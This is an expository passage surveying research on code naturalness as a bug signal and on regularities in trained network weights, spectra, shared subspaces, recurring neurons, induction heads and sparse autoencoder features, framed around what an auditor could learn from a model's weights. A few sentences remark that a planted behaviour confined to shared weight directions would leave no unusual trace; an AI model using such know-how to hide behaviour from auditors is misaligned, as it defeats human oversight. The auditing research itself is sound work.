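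Unrelated changes may therefore have produced part of the drop that Ray and colleagues measured. Someone who tidies code while fixing a bug is likely to replace unusual code with more conventional code, and the measured drop would include the effect of that tidying. The table gives some support to this. The drop is 0.39 bits for fixes that delete up to 100 lines but 0.72 bits for all fixes, so the largest fixes, which probably contain the most unrelated work, must show a bigger drop than the average.

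Tidying doesn't explain the 1.63-bit drop for one-line fixes as easily. But the researchers counted deleted lines separately for each file, so a commit that made the same unrelated change in 20 files could count as 20 one-line fixes. A fix can also lower the average by adding routine lines. If a programmer leaves a 7-bit line almost unchanged and adds three familiar lines at 4 bits each, the average falls to 4.75 bits, although the original line is as improbable as before. Added lines can't explain most of the smallest fixes, since more than two-thirds of the one-line and two-line bugs needed none.

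The two groups may also have studied different kinds of bugs. Ray and colleagues included mistakes that programmers made and corrected during development, and nearly all of the drop came from short-lived bugs. A collection with a larger share of long-lived bugs would show little or no drop, even with the same method.

### What the comparison implies about cause

If a fault made a line improbable, removing the fault should make the line more predictable, but in the cleaner data it usually doesn't. Jiang and colleagues also planted faults in working code automatically, using standard small alterations, and this did not significantly reduce the code's naturalness. They conclude that faults are probably not the root cause of unnaturalness, although the two are correlated.

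Improbable code and faulty code could be correlated because some lines do something unusual, such as combining operations that rarely occur together or handling a special case found in only one program. A model trained on other code will predict such lines badly, and programmers are more likely to get them wrong. The corrected line still has to do the same unusual thing, so it remains hard to predict.

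On this account, improbability helps find difficult code, which may deserve closer reading, but it doesn't identify mistakes. There is also little reason to expect that rewriting an improbable line in a more familiar form would remove a bug, though it might help a reader notice one.

### Why most improbable lines are sound

Jiang and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the lines flagged using naturalness alone are buggy. The main reason is that few lines are buggy to begin with.

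As an invented example, suppose a program has 100,000 lines, of which 200 are buggy, and a checker flags the 5,000 most improbable. If it catches 40 of the buggy lines, its precision is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. A random choice of 5,000 lines would catch about ten, so the checker does four times better than chance, but a programmer would still read 124 correct lines for every buggy one. Even a perfect ranking would reach only 4% precision, because at most 200 of the 5,000 flagged lines could be buggy.

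Flagging fewer lines would help only if the buggy ones were concentrated at the very top of the list. To catch 40 buggy lines and keep false alarms within the 30% that Coverity's customers tolerated, the checker could flag at most 17 of the 99,800 sound lines, instead of 4,960. The scores of buggy and sound lines overlap far too much for that, with a Cohen's d of 0.26.

The result is compatible with the favourable comparison with PMD and FindBugs. Ray and colleagues measured how much better a ranking was than random reading, and a better ranking can save effort for a team that was going to inspect 5% of its code anyway. Precision matters more when a tool interrupts programmers with warnings. Precision also depends on how a buggy line is defined. Ray and colleagues counted 2.2 million buggy lines in a corpus of 35.3 million, or about 6%, and any method will look more precise when there are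 so many to find.

### Results from larger language models

An n-gram model uses only a few neighbouring tokens, so a better model might separate faulty code from code that is merely unusual. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness*, give an example of a program that uses an object where it must be null. Every line is common, and only the combination is wrong. They therefore scored short chains of lines that depend on one another.

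Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 1,300 bugs in Java projects, ranking the lines of each faulty file. On their measure, a perfect ranking scores 1. Over the top 20% of the ranked lines, an n-gram model that scored lines separately got between 0.11 and 0.15 on the three collections they used, and chains raised this to between 0.13 and 0.19. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) had proposed replacing the n-gram model with a neural one trained on many projects. In Yang and colleagues' test, the neural model scored lower, between 0.05 and 0.08, perhaps because it captured less of each project's habits.

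*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that language models gave to buggy and corrected versions of 16,899 Java statements, with the same preceding code for both versions. It also estimated which versions had been in the models' training data, since a model may give a line a higher probability just because it was trained on it.

Whether buggy code was less probable than its correction depended on how the researchers combined the token probabilities. Perplexity, which reflects how improbable the tokens are on average, was lower for the corrected version in 49% to 58% of pairs when the training data contained both versions or neither. When the training data contained only the buggy version, two of the three models gave that version the lower perplexity in 56% of pairs. But when the researchers compared only the least probable token in each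 version, the corrected version's token was more probable in 68% to 79% of pairs, whatever the training data contained.

An average can hide a single improbable token. Suppose a line has nine tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.001. Its average surprise is about 1.1 bits, lower than the 1.3 bits of a line whose ten tokens all have probability 0.4, even though only the first line contains a very improbable token. The corrected statements tended to be longer, which gave them more chances to contain an improbable token, so length can't explain why their least probable tokens were more probable than those in the faulty statements.

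These are the most encouraging results for larger models, but they come from pairs in which one version was always faulty. A checker has to find the faulty line among hundreds of sound ones, without a corrected version for comparison. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had the models complete the code, and every model wrote the buggy statement considerably more often than the corrected one. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports about equal numbers of correct and buggy completions at places prone to bugs. At such places a model may give the faulty line the highest probability, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

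Code can be improbable for several harmless reasons. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) finds that perplexity peaks at constructions known to confuse people, which can be correct. Perplexity is only loosely related to confusion, however, and *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) calls it a "noisy signal of model expectation". *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) measured 2,254 files with 18 models and found that perplexity varied with both the model and the programming language. It was generally low for Java and high for Shell, a language for system commands. A threshold that works for one model or language may therefore not suit another.

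### Bugs that escape testing

Even a weak signal would be useful if it revealed bugs that testing misses. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after release with the same number that developers had caught earlier, in C, C++ and Java projects. They scored the lines of each faulty function with a 5-gram model trained on corrected code, then took the 90th percentile of those scores so that ordinary lines would not dilute the result.

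The scores did not significantly distinguish bugs found after release from those found before. The age of the code distinguished them much better. A randomly chosen bug found after release was in older code than one found before release about 81% of the time in C and C++, and about 69% of the time in Java. In C and C++, frequently changed code was also more likely to contain the bugs found after release. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions about the rest of the system, and that a change can break one of these while looking normal and passing every test.

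This comparison included only faulty functions, so it does not test whether faulty code is less natural than sound code. The researchers also replaced names with labels for their roles, which removes most of what makes one line harder to predict than another. They might have found a difference with a model that kept the names. Still, the result gives no reason to expect improbability to reveal the bugs that testers overlook.

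### Improbable code and broken rules

Improbability is weak evidence of a fault partly because a token can be improbable in two different situations. Suppose a programmer has to name a new variable and there are 1,000 equally suitable names. Each has a probability of 1/1,000, so any choice has a surprise of about 10 bits, and none is a mistake. Now suppose that 999 of 1,000 callers of a function test its result and one does not. Leaving out the test also has a surprise of about 10 bits, but it departs from a clear norm. A score based only on the probability of what the programmer wrote would be about the same in both cases.

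A checker that infers rules, like those that Engler and colleagues ran on Linux and OpenBSD, looks only for the second situation, and its report can include the rule that the code seems to have broken. Of the reports that researchers read from the rule-inferring and code-comparing tools, between 7% and 84% were real or potential bugs, compared with less than 1% of the lines selected by naturalness alone. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some researchers read only the top of a ranked list and because reports and lines are different units, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even so, rule-breaking code is often correct, as the many false alarms from PR-Miner and Juxta showed.

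The two kinds of evidence sometimes coincide. The Lucene line that created a folder without checking the result was improbable because it broke a common rule about such calls. Such rules may also explain why checking bugs were the exception in Jiang and colleagues' results. Programmers write the same few checks around the same operations, so adding a missing check restores a familiar pattern, whereas correcting a calculation that occurs in only one program leaves it as unusual as before.

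## Statistical regularity in trained weights

A checker can group calls to `kfree` by their name, but the weights of a neural network have no names. A weight of 0.03 in one network need not correspond to any particular weight in another. Researchers have still found regularities in trained weights by measuring how far the weights can be compressed, how weight matrices differ from random ones, and how much different models have in common. An auditor might hope to learn from these measurements how well a model was trained, which earlier model it came from, or what it does.

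### Matching units that have no names

A small network might have one input, four hidden units (the units between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the four results. Swapping two units along with their weights only changes the order of the terms in this sum. Four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so 24 different lists of weights describe the same network. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders.

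The same is true of deeper networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) explains that one can reorder the units of any hidden layer if one also reorders the next layer's weights to match. According to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), similar symmetries exist for the channels of image networks and for the attention heads of transformers, which pass information between tokens. When networks begin training from different random weights, nothing ensures that units in the same position have the same function, so comparing the networks' weights position by position is meaningless.

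The sizes of the weights aren't fixed either. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) therefore normalises both networks before matching their units.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to match hidden units between networks, a task researchers call alignment. The method gives each hidden unit a signature, which lists all its incoming weights and then all its outgoing weights. It then pairs the units of one network with those of a reference network to minimize the total squared difference between signatures. For a single hidden layer, a standard algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. With more layers, reordering one layer changes the signatures in the next, and *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) notes that finding the best overall match is NP-hard.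 The usual method aligns one layer at a time and repeats until the match stops improving.

If two networks are identical except for the order of their units, the procedure in *Deep Networks on Toroids* will almost surely recover the order. Networks from separate training runs may have no exact match, but the procedure will still pair every unit in one with a unit in the other. A unit with an unusual function will then be paired with one that has a different function, which is a problem for an auditor, who is most interested in the unusual units.

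Alignment matters much less after fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on narrower data. Fine-tuning changes the existing weights gradually, so the units should stay in their places. An auditor with both the original and fine-tuned models can usually compare their weights directly.

### How many bits a weight needs

Some regularities don't depend on the order of the units. One is how often each value occurs, which determines how far a program can compress the weights without losing information.

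Developers usually store the weights of large language models in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size), and seven give the mantissa, which fixes the number's exact value within that range. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent is −3 and its mantissa encodes the .25. Entropy is the minimum average number of bits needed to encode each part, given how often its values occur. If all 256 possible exponents were equally common, their entropy would be 8 bits.

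Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that the exponents of the weights in recent language models have an entropy of only about 2.6 bits. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values occur. The sign and mantissa were close to random, with almost as much entropy as they have bits. Their compression method, DFloat11, gives short codes to common exponents and leaves the sign and mantissa uncompressed. It reduced 15 models from 16 bits per weight to between 10.87 and 11.49, and restored every weight exactly.

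Other papers have similar findings. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the three most common exponents account for more than 67% of the weights and the seven most common for over 95%. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports entropies of 2.69 to 3.35 bits for the exponent and 6.97 bits for the seven-bit mantissa.

Bravo and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring weights help to predict one another. Encoding exponents in pairs saved between 0.007 and 0.235 bits per exponent, and encoding them in fours saved at most 0.429. Preceding tokens help far more in predicting code, probably partly because a network's units can appear in any order, so a weight's neighbours in the file are largely a matter of chance.

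The low entropy of the exponents has a simple explanation that involves little learning. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training adds up many random changes, which gives the weights a distribution from a family that includes the bell curve. Their formula puts the exponent's entropy between 1.6 and 2.67 bits for a bell curve. Calculating the entropy directly for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives about 2.5 bits, close to what Zhang and colleagues measured.

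Yang and colleagues call this concentration a statistical law of trained models, but untrained models seem to have it too, because developers usually draw the starting weights from a bell curve or a similarly simple distribution. Bravo and colleagues followed four small and medium-sized networks through their first 1,000 updates, and the entropy stayed fairly stable from the random start with two of the four training methods.

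Compressibility is therefore almost useless for judging training quality, and it is also a poor guide to a model's origin. Bravo and colleagues compressed models with code tables they had built for other models. A fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B needed 0.12 percentage points more storage for its exponents with the original model's table than with its own. But for the image network ConvNeXt-Base, the increase was only 0.14 points with a table from ConvNeXt-Large, a bigger network whose weights it can't have inherited.

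This entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not on where it occurs. Shuffling all the weights in a layer would leave the entropy unchanged but almost certainly ruin the model. Entropy therefore can't be used to determine what a model does, or whether its near-random mantissa bits are meaningless.

### Which parts of a weight matrix differ from noise

To study how weights work together, researchers treat each layer as a matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. Multiplying inputs by a matrix rotates and stretches them. If the inputs form a circle of radius 1, the outputs form an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 triples the length of inputs in one direction and halves the length of inputs at right angles to it. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 1,000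 singular values, each with its own input and output direction. Reordering the units doesn't change the singular values, so researchers can compare them between networks without first matching up their units.

Random matrices have predictable singular values. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a large matrix of this kind lie between

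σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers with 1,000 rows, 4,000 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02 lie between about 0.63 and 1.90. The weights fit this law before training, so a singular value of 5 afterwards would be a sign that the network had learnt something in the corresponding direction. Martin and Mahoney (2018) applied this theory to trained weight matrices in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) cautions that the range is only approximate for trained transformers, because their weights are no longer independent random numbers.

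In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that most singular values still followed a slightly modified version of the law after training. They concluded that a large fraction of the weights stays random and that a few large singular values hold what the network has learnt.

Two years later, the same researchers revised this account for transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which studied the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In a transformer, query and key matrices determine which tokens each token draws information from, value matrices determine what that information is, and an attention-output matrix combines the results. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix, while those of the attention-output matrices mostly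 fell within it. In Pythia, layers near the output differed more from noise than layers near the input.

The researchers checked whether these outliers were related to the data. They ran text through the models and found the directions in which each layer's inputs varied most. The singular vectors of the outliers tended to line up with these directions, and the others did not. They also removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from each type of matrix in Pythia and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth worsened predictions the most. But in the matrices of the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, removing the smallest tenth worsened them more than removing some of the middle tenths.

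Fine-tuning made the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy hardly changed. When they removed them after fine-tuning instead, accuracy fell sharply. An auditor who looked only at the largest singular values could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning added. The researchers suggest that safety training may also depend on the small values, but they tested only the question-answering task.

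Weight matrices that look random can still contribute to a network's accuracy. Staats and colleagues trained a small image network so that its weights stayed very close to their random starting values. It classified 44% of test images correctly, compared with 53% for an ordinary version. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values significantly reduced this network's accuracy but had a negligible effect on the ordinary version.

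### Heavy tails and training quality

Martin and Mahoney proposed that the singular values show how well a network has been trained. They argue that in well-trained networks the large squared singular values follow a power law, with values near λ occurring in proportion to λ^−α. Doubling λ makes values a quarter as common if α is 2, and a sixty-fourth as common if α is 6, so a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large values. Their theory puts well-trained layers between 2 and 6, overfitted ones below 2 and undertrained ones above 6. The free tool WeightWatcher calculates α without training or test data.

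This would be convenient for an auditor who has the weights but not the data, and later work has tried to explain why it might work. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, developed a probability distribution for the heavy-tailed spectra of trained matrices. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a score that needs only the final layer. Apart from a constant, it is

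½ log(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

where both means are of the squared singular values. If the squared values are all equal, the result is 0. If they are 4, 1 and ¼, the arithmetic mean is 1.75, the geometric mean is 1 and the result is about 0.28. Lower scores should go with better models. When Wilson and colleagues applied their theory to heavy-tailed spectra, they found a best degree of heaviness rather than a rule that heavier is always better.

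The score had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across a large set of image networks. For language models, the correlation was −0.66 among six Pythia models and −0.77 among six Qwen3.5 models. The language-model figures are weak evidence, because a rank correlation among six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, which the score may partly reflect. Wilson and colleagues report that the score failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off units before the last layer during training.

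Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, reject the whole approach. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each layer's average α was between 2 and 6, as the theory predicts. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting the fourth of the six layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and the network still gave the same answer as before for about 97% of the images. Yet resetting a layer often moved its α far above 6. When they filled a layer with new random numbers instead, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but α was still around 5 in some of these networks.

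They repeated the second test on two image networks and two versions of the language model GPT-2. The rank correlation between a layer's α and the model's performance was between −0.13 and 0.01. They also trained networks while keeping α within 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and all reached similar accuracy. They attribute the usual range of α partly to the standard ways of choosing starting weights. Training settings also matter, since *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that training on smaller batches of examples typically strengthens the effect that Martin and Mahoney describe.

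These experiments show that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good model. α may still be useful for comparing ordinarily trained models, because ordinary training doesn't replace whole layers with random numbers. But an auditor can't assume that a suspicious model was trained that way. Someone could also change α without changing the model's output by rescaling individual ReLU units, which alters the singular values.

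Even a reliable α would not indicate what a model does. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured average values of 3.87 and 4.01 for the two versions of GPT-2, which fall between the 3.38 and 4.29 they measured for the two image networks.

### Directions that many models share

A more ambitious idea is that models with the same architecture use the same few directions in their weights, whatever their task. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in more than 1,200 models.

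Their method treats each column of a weight matrix as a point. If a column has 768 numbers, the point lies in a space of 768 dimensions. The points from many models could be spread through the whole space, or they could lie close to a flat region with far fewer dimensions, as dots on a tilted sheet of paper lie in a plane although the room has three dimensions. Such a region is called a subspace. To find it, the researchers

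1. stack the aligned matrices for the same layer of every model and subtract the average;
2. find the directions along which the columns vary most;
3. keep enough directions to account for a chosen share of the variation and discard the rest;
4. rebuild each model from the average, the shared directions and the model's own coefficients, which specify how far to go in each direction.

If the rebuilt models still work, the shared directions must contain most of what the models need.

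One of the two largest collections consists of 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained for a different task on top of the same original weights. Sixteen or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation among the adapters. Adapters rebuilt from these directions performed well, even on tasks left out of the analysis, while adapters rebuilt from the discarded directions did much worse.

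Kaushik and colleagues also downloaded about 500 vision transformers, 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and 177 versions of GPT-2. They describe the vision transformers as having varied starting points, but they didn't filter them, and many probably descend from the same few public models. The table compares the accuracy of original and rebuilt image models.

| Models | Starting point | Original | Rebuilt |
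|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the collection | Varied, probably often shared | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five vision transformers outside it | Varied, probably often shared | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks | Some fine-tuned, some from scratch | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nine ResNet-50 networks | All from scratch | 81.0% | 77.9% |

Shared directions among fine-tuned models are not very surprising. Subtracting the average removes most of what the models inherited, so the directions describe how fine-tuning changed them. But the models all started from the same network, with its units in the same order and already responding to the same things. Fine-tuning for different tasks may mostly adjust how strongly the model uses abilities it already has.

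Models trained from scratch are a better test of whether the architecture alone leads to the same directions. Apart from the mixed group in the table, the evidence comes from the nine ResNet-50 networks, 20 image generators and 20 networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape. Generators rebuilt from the shared directions produced images and shapes of similar quality to the originals. For the image generators, this held even when the directions used to rebuild each one came only from the other 19. These results are hard to explain by inheritance, but they may partly reflect similar data, since image networks often learn similar detectors for edges and textures.

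The samples are small, and all three collections scored low on Kaushik and colleagues' own measure of whether a collection can support a reliable result. For each layer, that measure combines the number of models, the share of them with an α between 2 and 6, and how much α varies from model to model. It therefore relies partly on the range that Mason-Williams and colleagues dispute. For networks trained from scratch, the result also depends on how the models' units are aligned, because pairing the wrong units would make the models look less alike than they are.

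The researchers also offer a theory, but write that it "does not prove universality for the networks we study". It assumes that each task has an ideal solution, and describes how accurately one can find the main directions these solutions share from a limited number of trained models. The part of the error that comes from having few tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks. The theory doesn't imply that a few directions are enough, which only measurements can show. It covers the functions that networks compute, and applies to their weights only in an idealised case, similar to fine-tuning but not to training from scratch, where all the models start from the same weights and behave as if those weights had barely changed.

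This measurement comes closest of the three kinds to giving an auditor a reference population. If a model fits the shared directions of one family much better than those of another family with the same architecture, that would be some evidence of its origin. However, Kaushik and colleagues used the directions to compress, combine and adapt models, not to trace their origins. The directions also have no labels, so an auditor can't tell what a model does from its coefficients unless somebody has already worked out what each direction contributes.

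An auditor might instead examine the part of a model that the shared directions leave out, but that part can hold ordinary skills. When the five ResNet-50 networks in the table were rebuilt from the shared directions, the one that identifies cat and dog breeds fell from 93.5% to 83.8% accuracy, while the one that classifies satellite images lost only 0.1 points. The researchers also taught a vision transformer new tasks by training 10,000 coefficients instead of all 86 million weights. It reached 90.1% on flower photographs, compared with 98.8% for full training. A model that departs from the shared directions may therefore just be good at something the other models never learnt. A planted behaviour that used only the shared directions would also leave nothing unusual in the remainder.

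## Features and circuits that recur across networks

Kaushik and colleagues looked for directions that whole models share. Other researchers start with one small part of a network, work out what it responds to, and check whether other networks contain the same part. A part that recurs and serves a recognisable purpose would be a network's closest equivalent to a code idiom.

These researchers mostly study activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a given input. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture. A circuit is a group of connected network parts that carries out an identifiable computation.

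### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained for different tasks. Their main example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each detector responds to curves of one orientation. It has positive weights from earlier, simpler detectors whose preferred direction runs along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The researchers also built a curve detector by setting all the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

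Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other image networks, along with units that respond to fine detail on one side of an area and coarse detail on the other. If most features recurred like this, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features to consult when studying a new network. But they called their evidence anecdotal because they had compared only a couple of simple features. They also warned that two units can be active on the same pictures without detecting the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together, but only the fur detector should respond to a fur coat.

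### One method, many versions

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the claim on networks small enough to understand in full. In one task, the network was given two numbers, a and b, and had to return the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

A network can do this with rotations. It represents a as a rotation through the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represents b in the same way. Performing both rotations gives the angle for a + b. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

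2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. Each k from 1 to 56 gives a different working version, and a network can add the scores from several of them.

The method also works for other operations if a suitable set of matrices, called a representation, replaces the rotations. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven operations, using four random seeds each time. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. All the networks used the same general method, but changing only the seed often changed which representations they used.

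Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, a task with six useful representations. Most often a network learnt two, typically the same two, but some learnt others or more than two, and none learnt the largest. They call this weak universality, because the networks share a general method but not the specific features and circuits. An auditor who compared the networks part by part would find many differences unrelated to faults.

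### Neurons that respond to the same text

Researchers can't yet reconstruct everything a language model computes, so they usually compare models by their activations. They run two models on the same text, record how active each unit (usually called a neuron) is on each token, and calculate the correlation between a unit in one model and a unit in the other.

If a neuron in one model has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 on four tokens, and a neuron in another model has activations of 1, 1, 9 and 1 on the same tokens, their correlation is 1 because they rise and fall together. A neuron with activations of 4, 0, 4 and 0 has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the first. The order of the neurons in each model doesn't matter, because the shared text is a common reference for matching them, as function names are in code.

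In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied this method to sets of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the most correlated neuron over 100 million tokens. Because the best of thousands of candidates may match fairly well by chance, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8, against 0.2 for the mixtures, would have an excess correlation of 0.6.

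"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold that the paper acknowledges has no principled basis. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The models in each comparison shared an architecture and training data, which favoured agreement, so models from different developers would probably have fewer neurons in common.

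The neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, to a grammatical property such as the plural, or to a topic such as medicine. Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. These neurons respond most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

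*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a study of five models during training, reports that removing universal neurons, which recur across models, made predictions significantly worse. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained so at later stages.

### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce this effect:

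1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now records that A came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, draws on the position that records A as its previous token. This is the position of B.
3. The induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Its effect resembles that of the cache in models of code.

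To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more probable. The model can't use its knowledge of language to predict the tokens because they are random.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers. Induction heads require attention heads in different layers, so they never formed in models with one layer. In models with more layers, they appeared suddenly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th grew from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits.

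The two changes could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. When they altered one-layer models so that a single head could match on the previous token, those models improved in the same way. In small models without feedforward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement. For large models, they had only correlational evidence.

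In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. According to *What Survives the Reset* (2026), copying one induction circuit from a trained model into an untrained one gave about 80% of the benefit of copying the whole trained model, measured after further training on 30 million words.

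Induction heads make up a small part of a model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), only seven of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored in the top 5% on both tests that define induction heads.

### Attention heads and circuits that vary

Many other attention heads recur less reliably. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 5 to 50 copies of each of 26 small transformer designs, changing only the random seed. They gave the copies the same prompts and compared how strongly each head drew on each earlier token. They defined a head's stability as its average similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of each other copy, where 1 means identical patterns.

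In an eight-layer design, average head stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to affect the output more than stable heads in the same layer, so an auditor couldn't dismiss them as noise. Stability rose substantially when Bali and colleagues trained the models with a form of weight decay, a rule that keeps weights small.

Two networks can also perform similar computations in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models trained on code and found circuits for the same programming concepts in both, but the models differed in which layers held the circuits and how the circuits developed from layer to layer.

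Even within one model, the search for a circuit can give different results each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic search three times under each of five conditions. In three Pythia models, between 60% and 82% of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in all three runs, compared with only 1% of the connections specific to one condition. An auditor who found an unusual connection in a single search would therefore have little reason to expect another search to find it.

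### Feature dictionaries

Matching single neurons across networks can miss features the networks share, because a feature doesn't always have a neuron to itself. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The network also has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads that neuron's information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

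To separate such features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and z specifies how active each feature is. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h. The resulting set of features is called a dictionary.

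If a model had one true set of features, two dictionaries trained on it should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations with different random seeds and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by incoming weights and matching by outgoing weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows the two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees.

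Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries for Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features still had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

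Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, and on average about 75% of the features in one dictionary reappeared in another. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only the outgoing directions. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

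Most features reappeared in either nearly all the dictionaries or almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. But the unstable features of different dictionaries together covered much the same subspace, just as two maps can describe the same area with different axes. The model may therefore still contain the information a feature described, even if that feature is missing from a second dictionary.

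A feature with a convincing description isn't necessarily something the model learnt. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible explanations.

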